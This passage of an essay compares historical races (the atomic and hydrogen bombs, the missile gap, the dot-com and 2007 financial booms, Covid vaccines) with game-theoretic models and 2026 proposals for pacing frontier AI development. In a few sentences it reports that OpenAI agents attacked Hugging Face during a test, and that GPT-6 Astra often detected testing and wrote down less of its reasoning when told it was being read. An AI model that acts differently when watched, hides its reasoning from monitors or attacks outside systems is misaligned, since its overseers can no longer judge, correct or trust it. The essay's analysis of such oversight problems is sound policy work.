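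The people who had pressed for the hydrogen bomb did well. Teller got a second weapons laboratory at Livermore in 1952. Lewis Strauss, the commissioner who had argued hardest for the bomb, became chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission and led the case against Oppenheimer.

Galison and Bernstein show that most of the scientists changed sides at least once, so the outcome was not a reckless camp's victory over a careful one. Oppenheimer supported work on the hydrogen bomb during the war, opposed it in late 1945, supported it again from 1947 and turned against it in October 1949. Fermi changed his mind nearly as often. Bethe joined the work after the Korean War began in 1950, at first hoping to prove that the bomb was impossible. Much of the change therefore came from the incentive effect, as the same people became more willing to build the weapon when the danger from a rival seemed greater.

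### The missile gap, 1957–61

The Soviet Union tested a long-range missile in August 1957 and launched Sputnik that October. A month later the Gaither Report, by a panel of experts advising President Eisenhower, warned that the United States was falling behind. Daniel Ellsberg, a young economist, spent the following summer at RAND, a research organisation that worked for the US Air Force. Belfield quotes Ellsberg's memory of the secret estimates he saw there. The Air Force and the CIA expected the Soviets to have several hundred missiles by 1960 or 1961, possibly by 1959, and thousands later in the decade. A surprise attack could then have destroyed most American bombers on the ground.

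Ellsberg had written a school essay against nuclear weapons, but at RAND he worked seventy hours a week on how to deter a nuclear attack. He and a colleague didn't join the generous pension plan because they doubted they would live to collect it.

In 1961 he was working with the White House and the Pentagon on nuclear war plans, according to Inference's *Striking Second First*. That year he learned that the Soviets had only the four long-range missiles mentioned earlier, all at one site. The declassified intelligence estimate from September 1961 instead gives a range of 10 to 25 Soviet launchers. Both figures are far below the hundreds that RAND had feared.

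The count mattered less to Ellsberg than the Soviets' restraint. In the three years since their first test, they had chosen not to build the force they would have needed for a surprise attack. This made it hard for him to believe that they planned to conquer the world as Hitler had. Their leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was bluffing when he claimed to be turning out missiles like sausages.

Analysts in the US Army and Navy had given lower estimates of the Soviet missile force, but their superiors had set these aside. All the services had an interest in the estimates, because a large Soviet force would justify spending more on the Air Force and less on the others. The Air Force gained most from the scare, and John F. Kennedy used it in his 1960 presidential campaign. The build-up continued even after the United States discovered that there was no missile gap. By 1967 it had 1,000 Minuteman missiles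 alone.

Correcting the mistake in public may also have been risky. In October 1961 a senior defence official announced that the United States was well ahead. Belfield suggests that Khrushchev took the speech as a deliberate humiliation, and that it may have helped cause the Cuban missile crisis a year later. Khrushchev had other reasons for putting missiles in Cuba, but a country whose bluff has just been exposed has a motive to catch up quickly.

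### Belfield's warning

Szilárd and Ellsberg both feared nuclear weapons, but both helped their own side build them faster because they thought a dictatorship was ahead. Belfield argues that people who worry about AI could make the same mistake. They might believe that China is about to build advanced AI, support a huge American project to get there first, and discover too late that China wasn't trying. The AI safety community reminds him of RAND, including the long hours and the sense of knowing about a danger that others ignore. He has heard people there give the same reason as people at RAND for not paying into a pension.

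He guesses that the Manhattan Project brought nuclear weapons forward by perhaps a decade and the missile scare brought large missile forces forward by about five years. He advises people to be highly confident that a rival is sprinting before they support a sprint. Outsiders could look for evidence in government spending, in the location and use of computers, and in whether leading researchers suddenly stop publishing. He also warns experts to be suspicious when officials demand secrecy, and to remember that they have the power to refuse if a project can't succeed without them.

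One reader, Christian, objected that this judges the physicists with hindsight. If there was a real chance that Hitler would get the bomb, it was right to try to get it first. The disagreement is easier to settle with a simple rule. Let $q$ be the probability that the rival is racing, $G$ the benefit of racing if it is, and $L$ the harm done by racing if it isn't. Racing is then worthwhile only if

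$$q > \frac{L}{G + L}.$$

Suppose the benefit is four times the harm, so the threshold is 20 percent. A physicist who thought in 1941 that there was a 50 percent chance Germany had a serious project was right to join, even though Germany turned out not to have one. But if the same physicist put the chance at 5 percent by the end of 1944, fear of Germany was no longer a good reason to stay.

Belfield agrees that the scientists' early choices were defensible. Their response to better information is much harder to defend. By late 1944 the scientists at Los Alamos could see that Germany was out of the race, but only Rotblat left as a result. Projects acquire staff, budgets and new purposes, such as defeating Japan, which outlast the fear that started them.

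### Fund managers before the crash of 2000

In a financial boom, fund managers and their clients can compare results every quarter. In the late 1990s, the managers who bought technology shares were far ahead. Tony Dye, who ran investments at the British firm Phillips & Drew, had warned for years that shares were too expensive. He kept much of his clients' money out of them, and many clients left. He lost his job early in 2000, shortly before technology shares collapsed.

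Julian Robertson's Tiger Management, once among the largest hedge funds in the world, also avoided technology shares. Its assets fell from about $22 billion in 1998 to about $6 billion, and Robertson announced on 30 March 2000 that he was closing it. The Nasdaq index, which includes many technology companies, had peaked 20 days earlier and went on to lose more than three-quarters of its value. Robertson had also lost heavily on the Japanese yen, so his caution about technology wasn't his only problem.

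These departures are closer to a pure selection effect than anything in the nuclear cases. Dye and Robertson stayed as careful as before, but their clients moved the money to less careful managers, and the market rose further. The managers who joined the boom didn't reliably survive it either. Stanley Druckenmiller, who ran George Soros's main fund, bought technology shares near the top, lost billions and left in April 2000. Jeremy Grantham's firm, GMO, lost many clients by staying out, but it survived and gained others after the crash.

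The investors who did best in the technology bubble bought in and got out in time. Brunnermeier and Nagel (2004), in *Hedge Funds and the Technology Bubble*, found that hedge funds as a group invested heavily in technology shares and often sold individual shares before their prices fell. Many of the funds apparently knew that prices were too high and bought anyway. An AI developer that plans to race now and slow down just before the danger point is relying on similar timing, but has no daily price to guide it.

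### Citigroup keeps dancing

Charles Prince, the chief executive of Citigroup, gave the best-known description of this pressure in July 2007, when he told the Financial Times that "as long as the music is playing, you've got to get up and dance". He was talking about loans for company takeovers, not the mortgages that later did the bank most harm. He resigned that November as its mortgage losses mounted, and the US government later put $45 billion into the bank to keep it going.

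In 2010 Prince told the official inquiry into the crisis that one bank couldn't have withdrawn from this lending alone, because its staff would have left. Henry Paulson, Treasury secretary in 2007, writes in his memoirs that Prince asked him at a dinner that June whether regulators could order the banks not to take such risks. Prince had reason to excuse himself in 2010, but by Paulson's account he had asked for a common rule before the crash. JPMorgan Chase had cut back on risky mortgages from late 2006. It benefited from this caution because the crash came soon afterwards, and it came through well enough to buy two failing rivals in 2008.

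Mortgage data provide stronger evidence than Prince's remark. In *Credit Booms and Lending Standards* (2012), Dell'Ariccia, Igan and Laeven studied American mortgage applications from before the crisis. When large new lenders entered an area, existing lenders began to turn down fewer applicants. This change within the same lenders points to the incentive effect. But new lenders may have chosen areas where loans seemed safer. The study also found that standards fell more where lenders could sell their loans to investors.

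Competition can favour careful banks. Jayaratne and Strahan (1998) found that loan losses fell after American states let banks open branches more freely, apparently because better-run banks grew at the expense of the others. Careful banks had an advantage there because bad loans soon hurt the bank that made them. During the housing boom, rising prices hid bad loans for years, and many lenders had sold the loans before the losses appeared.

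### Covid-19 vaccines, 2020

The race for a Covid-19 vaccine was closer than any of the nuclear races, but the leading Western companies still completed their main safety checks. On 8 September 2020 the heads of nine companies, including Pfizer, BioNTech, Moderna and AstraZeneca, jointly pledged not to ask for approval or emergency authorisation until a large final-stage trial had shown that their vaccine was safe and effective. President Trump had suggested that a vaccine might be ready before the election on 3 November, and many people feared that politics would decide the timing.

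The pledge committed the companies to little beyond what the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already required. The FDA had said in June that a vaccine should prevent at least half of cases. In October it added that companies should follow at least half of a trial's participants for two months after their last dose. The White House had resisted this condition, which ruled out authorisation before the election. Pfizer had hoped for results by the end of October, but it applied on 20 November and received authorisation on 11 December. Moderna received authorisation a week later.

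No company could have gained much by breaking the pledge, because the FDA would have refused an early application and rivals faced the same rule. Public money also made waiting cheaper. In July the United States agreed to pay Pfizer and BioNTech $1.95 billion for 100 million doses if the FDA authorised them, and it paid for much of Moderna's development. Governments also helped companies manufacture doses while trials were still running. Much of the time saved came from this overlap, at the risk of having to throw the doses away.

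Companies that came second also did well, since the first company couldn't make enough vaccine for everyone. AstraZeneca stopped its trials in September after a participant fell ill, and the American trial stayed closed for more than six weeks. Johnson & Johnson stopped for less than two weeks in October. Both companies later supplied vaccines to many countries. Merck, which had also signed the pledge, dropped out in January 2021 because its vaccines produced a weak immune response.

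Developers outside this system took more risk. Russia approved its Sputnik V vaccine in August 2020, after trials in 76 people, and China began giving vaccines to soldiers and some workers before final-stage results were available. Sputnik V later appeared to work well in a large trial, so Russia's early approval may have succeeded medically, although many Russians were reluctant to take the vaccine. The careful developers' delay also did harm, because Covid-19 was killing more than a thousand Americans a day by the middle of November.

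### The cases compared

| Case | Who joined | Who left or lost their position | Who gained | Was the rival close? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | Physicists who feared Hitler | Rotblat | The United States, with a four-year monopoly | Until mid-1942 |
| Hydrogen bomb | Teller, Lawrence and Alvarez, later Bethe | Oppenheimer, partly for other reasons | Teller and Strauss | Working on it, but about three years behind |
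| Missile gap | Analysts such as Ellsberg | Nobody prominent, but officials set aside low estimates | The Air Force and Kennedy's campaign | No |
| Financial booms | Funds and banks whose rivals were earning more | Dye and Robertson before the crash, Druckenmiller and Prince after losses | Investors who sold in time, and JPMorgan | Yes, and everyone could see it |
| Covid-19 vaccines | Drug companies and governments | Merck, because its vaccines were weak | Pfizer, BioNTech and Moderna | Yes, within about a week |

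A close rival doesn't seem to be enough to make developers careless. The vaccine companies were nearly level but kept to their trials. They had a regulator that could hold all of them back, and several of them could win. The Manhattan Project accepted what Compton believed was a risk to all life when its rival had almost stopped. Careful people lost their places most clearly in the 1990s boom, when clients could move their money in a day. In the nuclear projects, most people with doubts kept working.

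### How far does the comparison reach?

These cases can't show how often people are wrong about a race. Historians are drawn to wars, crashes and famous weapons, and usually not to projects that slowed down quietly and harmed nobody. Stefan, another reader of Belfield's essay, pointed out that both of its main examples support the same conclusion. Belfield agreed that he hadn't shown a general pattern and said he had meant to offer a cautionary tale. He mentions American bomber estimates in the 1950s as another false alarm. He also describes a Soviet false alarm. The USSR built a vast biological weapons programme partly because it assumed that the United States would cheat on the 1972 treaty banning such weapons. But people also underestimate their rivals, as Los Alamos did with the first Soviet atomic bomb.

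The nuclear races were more secretive than competition between American AI companies, so they are a poor guide to it. Anyone at Anthropic can use OpenAI's latest public model, and researchers move between the two companies, while Oppenheimer had no way to test a Soviet bomb. American AI companies are therefore unlikely to discover that the rivals they were racing never existed. The comparison fits better where information is scarce, as with unreleased models or a possible Chinese state project. Unlike Los Alamos, commercial developers are also under pressure to keep investors and customers, who can leave them as Dye's clients left him.

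People disagree about how much winning an AI race would be worth. The Soviet Union built both the atomic and the hydrogen bomb after the United States did and remained a superpower for decades, although Teller had thought that coming second would be hopeless. Four years of American monopoly on the atomic bomb didn't stop it from building its own. People in a race seem prone to overrate coming first. AI could be different, because an AI system might help its owner design the next one, which an atomic bomb doesn't do. This recursive self-improvement could let a small lead grow.

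The danger is just as disputed, and harder to measure. Konopinski could check whether the air would ignite by comparing the energy a reaction would release with the energy it would lose. The vaccine companies could count how many people fell ill with and without the vaccine, and the FDA could tell them in advance what result it wanted. AI developers have no accepted theory for calculating the chance of losing control of an advanced system, and they can't run a trial in which they lose control of some systems and count how often harm follows.

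## When will rivals slow down together by choice?

The vaccine companies had a regulator that made all of them wait. No regulator can yet do that to every frontier developer, so a company that slows down has to hope that its rivals will too. In September 2026, the economists Fudenberg and Koh asked when firms that care only about profit would agree to pacing, which means slowing capability development, without ending it for good, so that safety work can keep up. They find that rivals can pace without any law if the danger is great enough. But over a wide range of danger levels, they may race even though both would rather pace.

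### Two firms that can outrun safety

In the model, each of two firms chooses a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (a race), and can change it at any time. A firm's capability is its total past progress. Safety, which includes research on controlling AI and society's preparations for it, advances at a fixed rate $g$ between 0 and 1, so the capability of a firm at full speed grows faster than safety does.

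A disaster can happen only while the more capable firm is ahead of safety, and it would end both firms' profits for good. In the full model, the risk can grow as that firm gets further ahead, but the arithmetic is simplest if the yearly risk is a constant, $\lambda$, which economists call the hazard.

A firm with capability $A_i$ earns profit at the rate $e^{\alpha A_i - \beta A_j}$ when its rival has capability $A_j$. The parameter $\alpha$ measures how much a firm's own capability raises its profit, and $\beta$ measures how much its rival's capability lowers it. Since $\alpha$ is larger than $\beta$, both firms earn more when they advance together.

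Suppose the firms start level with each other and with safety, and each earns 1 a year. If both pace, their capabilities grow at rate $g$, so each firm's profit grows at $g(\alpha - \beta)$. If they discount future profits at a yearly rate $r$, pacing forever is worth

$$\frac{1}{r - g(\alpha - \beta)}.$$

If both race, profit grows faster, at $\alpha - \beta$, but a disaster could end it at any time. The hazard acts like an extra discount, so racing forever is worth

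$$\frac{1}{r + \lambda - (\alpha - \beta)}.$$

Pacing pays more when its denominator is smaller, which means when

$$\lambda > (1 - g)(\alpha - \beta).$$

The right-hand side is the profit growth the firms give up by pacing. If safety advances at half the speed of a race ($g = 0.5$) and $\alpha - \beta$ is 0.04, the cutoff is 0.02. Both firms then prefer pacing if racing carries a disaster risk of more than about 2 percent a year. At a discount rate of 10 percent, pacing is worth 12.5 years of current profit, while racing is worth 11.1 years if the disaster risk is 3 percent a year and 14.3 years if it is 1 percent.

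When AI research speeds up, firms give up more growth by pacing. If their top speed doubled and safety advanced as before, they would give up three times as much, and the cutoff would rise from 2 to 6 percent a year. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, so this is a realistic worry unless the danger or the pace of safety work has also grown.

### Why they may race anyway

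Below the cutoff, pacing can't last. Whatever its rival does, a firm that races forever gets at least the value of a joint race, which is more than it would get from pacing.

Above the cutoff, a firm can still lose by slowing down alone. Suppose a leader is level with safety and its rival will race regardless. By slowing to $g$, the leader gives up $(1-g)\alpha$ of yearly growth. It would give up less in a joint slowdown, because here the rival's progress keeps reducing its profit. Slowing down alone is therefore worthwhile only if $\lambda$ is above $(1-g)\alpha$. With $\alpha = 0.10$ and $\beta = 0.06$, that is 5 percent a year.

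| Yearly hazard in the example | What can last |
|---|---|
| Below 2% | Only racing |
| 2% to 5% | Racing or pacing |
| Above 5% | Only pacing |

In the middle range, each firm paces if it expects the other to, and races otherwise. Fudenberg and Koh give an example in which a leader with a small head start slows down until its racing rival catches up, and then races again. The leader earns about 1.5 percent less than if it had raced throughout, because it gave up its lead for only a short period of safety.

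Each firm can keep the other pacing by threatening to race. Both pace as long as neither has raced, and if either does, both race forever after. The threat is believable because racing is the best reply to a rival that races.

The middle range is $(1-g)\beta$ wide, so it widens the more a rival's progress hurts a firm's profit. Firms that compete fiercely for the same customers are therefore more likely to need each other's trust.

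Firms can also wait too long to slow down. If their models are already ahead of safety, they could pause completely until safety catches up, but their existing models remain dangerous in the meantime. With the same numbers and a hazard of 3 percent, a pause is worthwhile only if safety can catch up within about 2.6 years; otherwise, both firms prefer to keep racing.

### Models that rivals can't see

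Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms that see a rival's model only when the rival deploys it, after a delay of $L$ years. A firm that secretly stops pacing can then race for $L$ years before anyone responds. This gives it a lead of $(1-g)L$, which it keeps even if its rival starts racing too, so a longer delay makes cheating more attractive.

In the example, pacing can continue despite a delay of up to 4.8 years if the hazard is 3 percent. If the hazard is 2.1 percent, just above the cutoff, the limit is about five months. Anthropic had a Mythos-class model for about four months before it released one to the public, so delays of roughly that length occur. The delay stops mattering when the hazard is above 5 percent, because a firm would not want to race in secret.

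Fudenberg and Koh's firms can keep responding to what they see, so they gain less from cheating. Teams in the 2013 model by Armstrong and colleagues choose their safety level only once, so learning that a rival is close can only tempt them to cut corners. This is why knowing a rival's capability often makes a race more dangerous in the 2013 model, which seems to contradict Fudenberg and Koh's result.

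In this version of their model, a system does no harm until its developer deploys it. That assumption is too optimistic, because OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face during a test.

### What if one firm doubts the danger?

The two firms in the model are equally careful and agree about the hazard, but a race can start if just one of them thinks the hazard is lower. Suppose one firm puts it at 3 percent and the other at 1 percent. The firm that estimates 1 percent expects 14.3 from racing and 12.5 from pacing, so it races whatever its rival does. The other firm then does best by racing too, because its estimate of 3 percent is below the 5 percent at which slowing down alone would be worthwhile.

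A third firm would make pacing harder because any one firm can push capability past safety. The model also leaves out the possibility that reckless firms replace careful ones.

Other simplifications in the model may make pacing look harder than it is. Its firms count only their own lost profits, and Fudenberg and Koh note that firms that cared about harm to society would pace more readily. The model also fixes the rate of safety progress, whereas a real company can try to raise it by moving staff from capability work to safety.

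### Two states and a moratorium

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, ask a similar question about two states that could build superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds people in nearly all economically important work. Each state chooses once whether to race or pause. Racing makes a state faster, but if it wins, there is a 15 percent chance that it loses control of its AI. A state that pauses takes no such risk and may still win. A safe win is worth 1, and the outcome depends on four variables:

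- the capability gap, $\Delta$, which is how far ahead the leader is
- the winner's advantage, $W$, from 0 to 1, where a state that loses to a safe winner gets $1 - W$
- the cost of uncontrolled superintelligence, $C$, which both states suffer
- technological uncertainty, $\sigma$, about whether and how anyone can build superintelligence, which in the formulas makes the winner depend more on luck

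Let $q$ be the chance that a state's rival wins if both make the same choice, and let $s = 0.85$ be the chance that a racing winner keeps control. A state prefers to pause alongside a rival that pauses if

$$C \ge \frac{Wq}{1-s}\left(1 - e^{-(1-s)/\sigma}\right) - 1.$$

It prefers to pause even if its rival races when

$$C \ge \frac{sWq}{1-s}\left(e^{(1-s)/\sigma} - 1\right) - 1.$$

The table applies these conditions to both states.

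| Situation | A mutual pause can last if $C$ is above | A mutual race can last if $C$ is below |
|---|---|---|
| Level states, $W = 1$, $\sigma = 0.1$ | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Level states, $W = 0.7$, $\sigma = 0.1$ | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| Level states, $W = 1$, $\sigma = 0.2$ | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| One state ahead by 0.2, $W = 1$, $\sigma = 0.1$ | 3.6 | 1.4 |

Between 1.6 and 8.9 in the top row, the states face the same problem as Fudenberg and Koh's firms in the middle range. Either a pause or a race can last. A smaller prize for winning or more uncertainty makes a pause easier to reach.

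In the unequal race in the bottom row, if $C$ is 2, the leader pauses because it will probably win anyway, but the laggard races because it would otherwise probably lose. The laggard then wins 38 percent of the time, so the risk of disaster is about 6 percent, compared with 15 percent if both race.

If a government thought losing control would be ten times as bad as a safe win would be good, it should pause in all four situations. Roussel and colleagues argue that states are moving in that direction, citing open letters, opinion polls, the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park and new government AI safety institutes. This evidence shows growing concern, but not how any government would weigh a catastrophe against defeat by a rival. The result also depends on how risky states think racing is. If they put the risk at 5 percent instead of 15, the lowest $C$ for a mutual pause between states that are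 level in the race would rise from 1.6 to 2.9.

The paper is a preprint that hasn't been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors work with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. Roussel and colleagues accept that self-interest may not be enough if states can't verify a pause. Progress in AI could also work against a pause. It may make governments more afraid of losing control, but it also makes them surer that someone can build superintelligence, and in the model lower uncertainty encourages racing.

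### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

In both models, rivals in the middle range need two things to slow down together: a way to see whether the others are slowing down, and a reason to expect bad consequences if they speed up. Few of the real-world attempts at restraint provide either.

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI made one of the earliest promises to stop competing under certain conditions. If a safety-conscious project that shared its values came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) first, OpenAI would help that project instead. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, which defends nonprofit control of OpenAI, quotes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, as saying that "our goal isn't to be the ones to build it".

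A laggard that kept this promise would solve the problem in the bottom row of the table, because the leader could pause without anyone trying to overtake it. But OpenAI decides for itself whether a rival is close enough and careful enough. It seems unlikely to decide in a rival's favour, since several frontier developers exist because their founders distrusted the others. A rival could see whether OpenAI had stopped releasing models but not whether it had stopped training them, and the clause sets no penalty for breaking the promise. OpenAI doesn't appear to have ever acted on the promise.

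### A letter and a round of endorsements

In the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development, because the world doesn't yet have them. The letter had 1,171 signatures in late July, and Fudenberg and Koh cite a later count of 1,386. The signatories include Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta AI's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao.

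John Schulman, chief scientist of the startup Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed partly because the letter "helps establish common knowledge" about the possible need to coordinate. Each company can now see that senior people at its rivals share its worry, and knows that its rivals can see the same. Fudenberg and Koh assume this shared understanding in their model. But the signatories didn't promise to slow down, so there is no commitment for rivals to verify or break.

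In September Amodei called for a slowdown. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* lists the three steps he proposed. Companies would admit independent evaluators. Democratic governments and the industry would set the pace together. The United States would coordinate with China on safety while keeping its export controls. Within 24 hours, according to Martin, the leaders of OpenAI, Google and xAI had agreed that development should slow.

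Their agreement didn't specify how much anyone would slow down, or when, so Google broke no commitment when it released four Gemini 4 models that autumn. Even a company that intended to race would have had reason to endorse the idea, because it would also gain if its rivals slowed down.

An action that costs money is better evidence. Altman said the same weekend that safety concerns would delay OpenAI's stock market listing, and rivals can easily check whether a company has gone public. But staying private doesn't stop a company from training models. Martin also points out that AI shares fell after the calls for a slowdown, which gives companies a strong reason not to follow through.

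### Evaluators inside the companies

The pledges by Amodei and Altman to admit evaluators come closer to what Fudenberg and Koh recommend. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) describes the purpose as letting independent people check a company's safety measures and how it applies them. Fudenberg and Koh add a strategic benefit: a company gains less from a secret sprint if an evaluator such as METR reveals its progress before release, because rivals can respond sooner.

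This works only if evaluators can report quickly and publicly. METR's assessment of Anthropic took eleven weeks, and Anthropic cut details that it said could help others go faster. An evaluator could avoid part of this problem by publishing only the start dates of large training runs and how fast capability is rising. Rivals would then have the information they need to pace themselves, without learning much about methods that would help them go faster.

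The pledges don't specify a penalty either. A company could restrict what its evaluators see, and rivals would find out only if the evaluators complained or left. That would still give rivals more warning than watching public releases does.

### A limit based on perplexity

Rivals also need a common measure of progress. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on 22 November 2026, Pachocki suggests perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in text that the developer has kept out of training. Lower scores are better. On OpenAI's main test, log-perplexity fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for the model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability assigned to the correct token rose from 37 to 47 percent.

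Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a score of 0.68 to 0.70, though he doesn't know what they will be. He wants developers to agree on a level that none of them will pass until they can understand and monitor AI better. One possible milestone is a successor to current monitors, which read the reasoning a model writes before it answers.

Altman and Brockman took up the idea eight days later in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They propose limiting how far superintelligence may surpass people and raising the limit as safety techniques and human abilities improve. This resembles pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where capability rises only as fast as safety.

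A cap on perplexity would catch some progress that a cap on computing power would miss. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a member of METR who notes that much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using computing power more efficiently. But Pachocki concedes that perplexity doesn't capture the large gains from having models reason step by step, so a company could stop at the agreed score and keep making its models more capable that way. He also accepts that the score doesn't correspond to any useful task and that nobody knows how low it can go.

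Comparing companies is even harder because they use different test texts and training data. OpenAI measures its models on its own internal code, which outsiders don't have. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Microsoft's AI chief also said companies' scores aren't directly comparable.

An independent evaluator could avoid this problem by testing every company's models on the same secret text and scoring them per character, because different models divide text into tokens differently. The evaluator would also have to check that each company had submitted its best model. Companies normally want to do well on a test, but under a cap they would gain by submitting a weaker model.

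OpenAI has promised to keep publishing its scores, although they show competitors where it stands. A company planning to speed up in secret would be less willing to publish them, so the promise is more convincing than an endorsement, even if outsiders can't yet check the figures.

Another article in Diario TI points out that Altman and Brockman don't say where the plan's first limit would be, who would enforce it or what would happen to a company that crossed it. In a post quoted by NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Altman called the proposal "a high-level idea" whose details will matter a lot. Without an agreed penalty, rivals could respond to a breach only by racing again. That threat would deter a company that prefers pacing to a race, but not one that is sceptical of pacing. Amodei welcomed the measure, but he thinks compliance should be mandatory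 because a single company that ignored the rules could endanger the public.

### Talks between the United States and China

After President Trump met Xi Jinping in September 2026, the United States announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which China's statement called the China-U.S. AI Dialogue, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Neither government appears to have accepted a limit on training, so there is no slowdown for the other to verify. If one government hid an incident or left the talks, the other would lose some information and could respond however it liked.

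The channel could still make a later agreement more likely. If each government learned about serious accidents on the other side, both might come to see losing control as more harmful. How harmful they think it would be is the most important variable in Roussel and colleagues' model.

In the same model, safety talks with China partly conflict with the export controls that Amodei also wants to keep. A lead makes it easier for the United States to pause but gives China more reason to race, because China would probably lose if both paused. For both states to pause, the harm from a catastrophe must be at least 1.6 if they are level and 3.6 if one is 0.2 ahead.

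Keeping the lead may still be safer. If $C$ is 2, level states face no risk of disaster if they pause together and a 15 percent risk if they race. When one state is ahead, the risk is about 6 percent, because only the laggard races. On these numbers, giving up the lead would be safer only if the two governments had more than a 62 percent chance of agreeing to pause and keeping to it.

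## Which binding rules would stop caution from costing ground?

A law can bind a developer that would never join a voluntary slowdown. It can reduce the gain from cutting safety, reduce the ground a developer loses by being cautious, or determine who may compete. The example of the two couriers who ride through red lights shows how differently these three approaches work.

Each courier gains 30 by riding through, whatever the other does, so an expected fine of more than 30 would make both of them stop. If the fine is 50, the police have to catch more than 60 percent of offences. The restaurant could instead give some of the deliveries to the slower courier. Once that share is above 30 percent, stopping pays better even if the other courier rides through, and a careful courier has less reason to quit. Or the city could require a licence and take it away from reckless riders. It would have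 to identify them, and an expensive licence would keep out poor couriers however carefully they rode.

### Amodei's five principles

In his essay of 30 November 2026, Amodei set out five principles for an American law that would cover only companies at or near the frontier. Mynavi News and Diario TI list them:

1. Companies would assess a model's risks when they start training it and when they start using it internally, as well as at release. They would also have to disclose serious incidents.
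2. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and national security. The authorities could block a release, a training run or internal use that posed an unacceptable risk.
3. Every frontier company would have to admit embedded evaluators.
4. A company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successors. An agency could extend the wait, and safety work would be exempt.
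5. An agency would set capability thresholds. It could block the training or deployment of a model that crossed one without matching improvements in safety.

In June, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for compulsory testing, based on the Federal Aviation Administration's certification of aircraft, and for a power to block deployment. The November principles go further by also covering training and internal use, which matters because companies keep their best models in-house for months.

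Risk assessments and evaluators mainly make carelessness easier to detect, so they deter a developer only if detection has consequences. Mowshowitz wants to see how a law would impose those consequences. He doubts that anyone could write a reporting rule that xAI, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI or Google would find hard to game if they chose to.

### What a 60-to-90-day wait would do

Amodei compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, according to Freedom Bunker. The wait is meant to stop AI research from building on its own results faster than people can study them.

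Suppose that each new model halves the time needed to build the next one, starting from eight months. The first four gaps between models are then 8, 4, 2 and 1 months, and all later models arrive within 16 months of the start. If work on each successor can begin only after a 90-day wait, those gaps become 11, 7, 5 and 4 months, and no later gap falls below three. A company could then build at most about four models a year, or six with a 60-day wait. The rule slows a company only a little while models take most of a year to develop, and most when recursive self-improvement would otherwise shrink the gaps toward zero.

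If every developer has to wait three months after training a new model, a careful one can spend that time examining its model without losing ground to rivals. A small lead also becomes less decisive, since it can't grow as quickly. But the company that finishes training first also finishes waiting first, so companies still have a reason to hurry through training.

A developer could try to evade the rule by continuing to use its older models for research during the wait, which would make the gaps shorter than in the example. It could also improve its models in steps too small for any new model to count as much more capable, or describe capability research as safety work. The New Indian Express notes that a data centre training a successor looks the same from outside as one answering questions about recipes, and that the 1963 test ban treaty left out underground nuclear tests, which other countries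 couldn't detect from a distance. So the wait would probably be unenforceable without evaluators inside the company who could see what its internal models were doing.

### Who has to prove that a model is safe?

The power to block a model directly reduces the gain from cutting back on safety, because a developer gets little from finishing a model early if it can't use or sell it. How strongly this power deters developers depends on what happens when the tests are inconclusive.

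According to 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, GPT-6 Astra could detect about half the time that it was being tested, and it wrote down less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. The testers told OpenAI they couldn't say whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it. A rule that required OpenAI to show that the risk was acceptable, as a drug company has to show that a vaccine works, would have delayed the release, while a rule that required a regulator to show that the risk was unacceptable would have allowed it. Requiring the developer to show that the risk is acceptable is much better for careful developers, because a company that tests less would no longer benefit from not knowing whether its model is safe.

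It also gives officials more power. Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video startup Argil, complains that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but not about aligning the officials who could switch it off, Freedom Bunker reports. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) quotes Amodei's partial answer, which is that blocking decisions should follow a "well-defined administrative process". Without such a process, friends in government could help a reckless developer do better than a careful one.

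### Hassabis's standards body

In July 2026 Hassabis proposed a milder arrangement in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action on AI safety* describes it as a standards body under federal oversight, modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which the securities industry funds to regulate its own brokers. The body would use benchmarks to decide which models count as frontier models and would exempt startups and universities working below that level.

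Under Demis Hassabis's proposal for a U.S.-led global AI watchdog, developers would submit models up to 30 days before release. Submission would be voluntary at first and could become a condition for releasing a model in the United States, according to The Indian Express' *Demis Hassabis says AGI could arrive within years*. Leading AI companies would pay for the watchdog and independent technical experts would run it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *DeepMind chief urges Washington to back global AI watchdog* (2026). Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reports that the watchdog could also coordinate an industry-wide slowdown if the dangers grew.

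While the scheme is voluntary, a careful company can lose up to 30 days to a reckless one that skips it. Making it compulsory would delay both equally. But the examination happens only before release, so a developer could still use an unexamined model to build the next one. Amodei's principles would prevent this.

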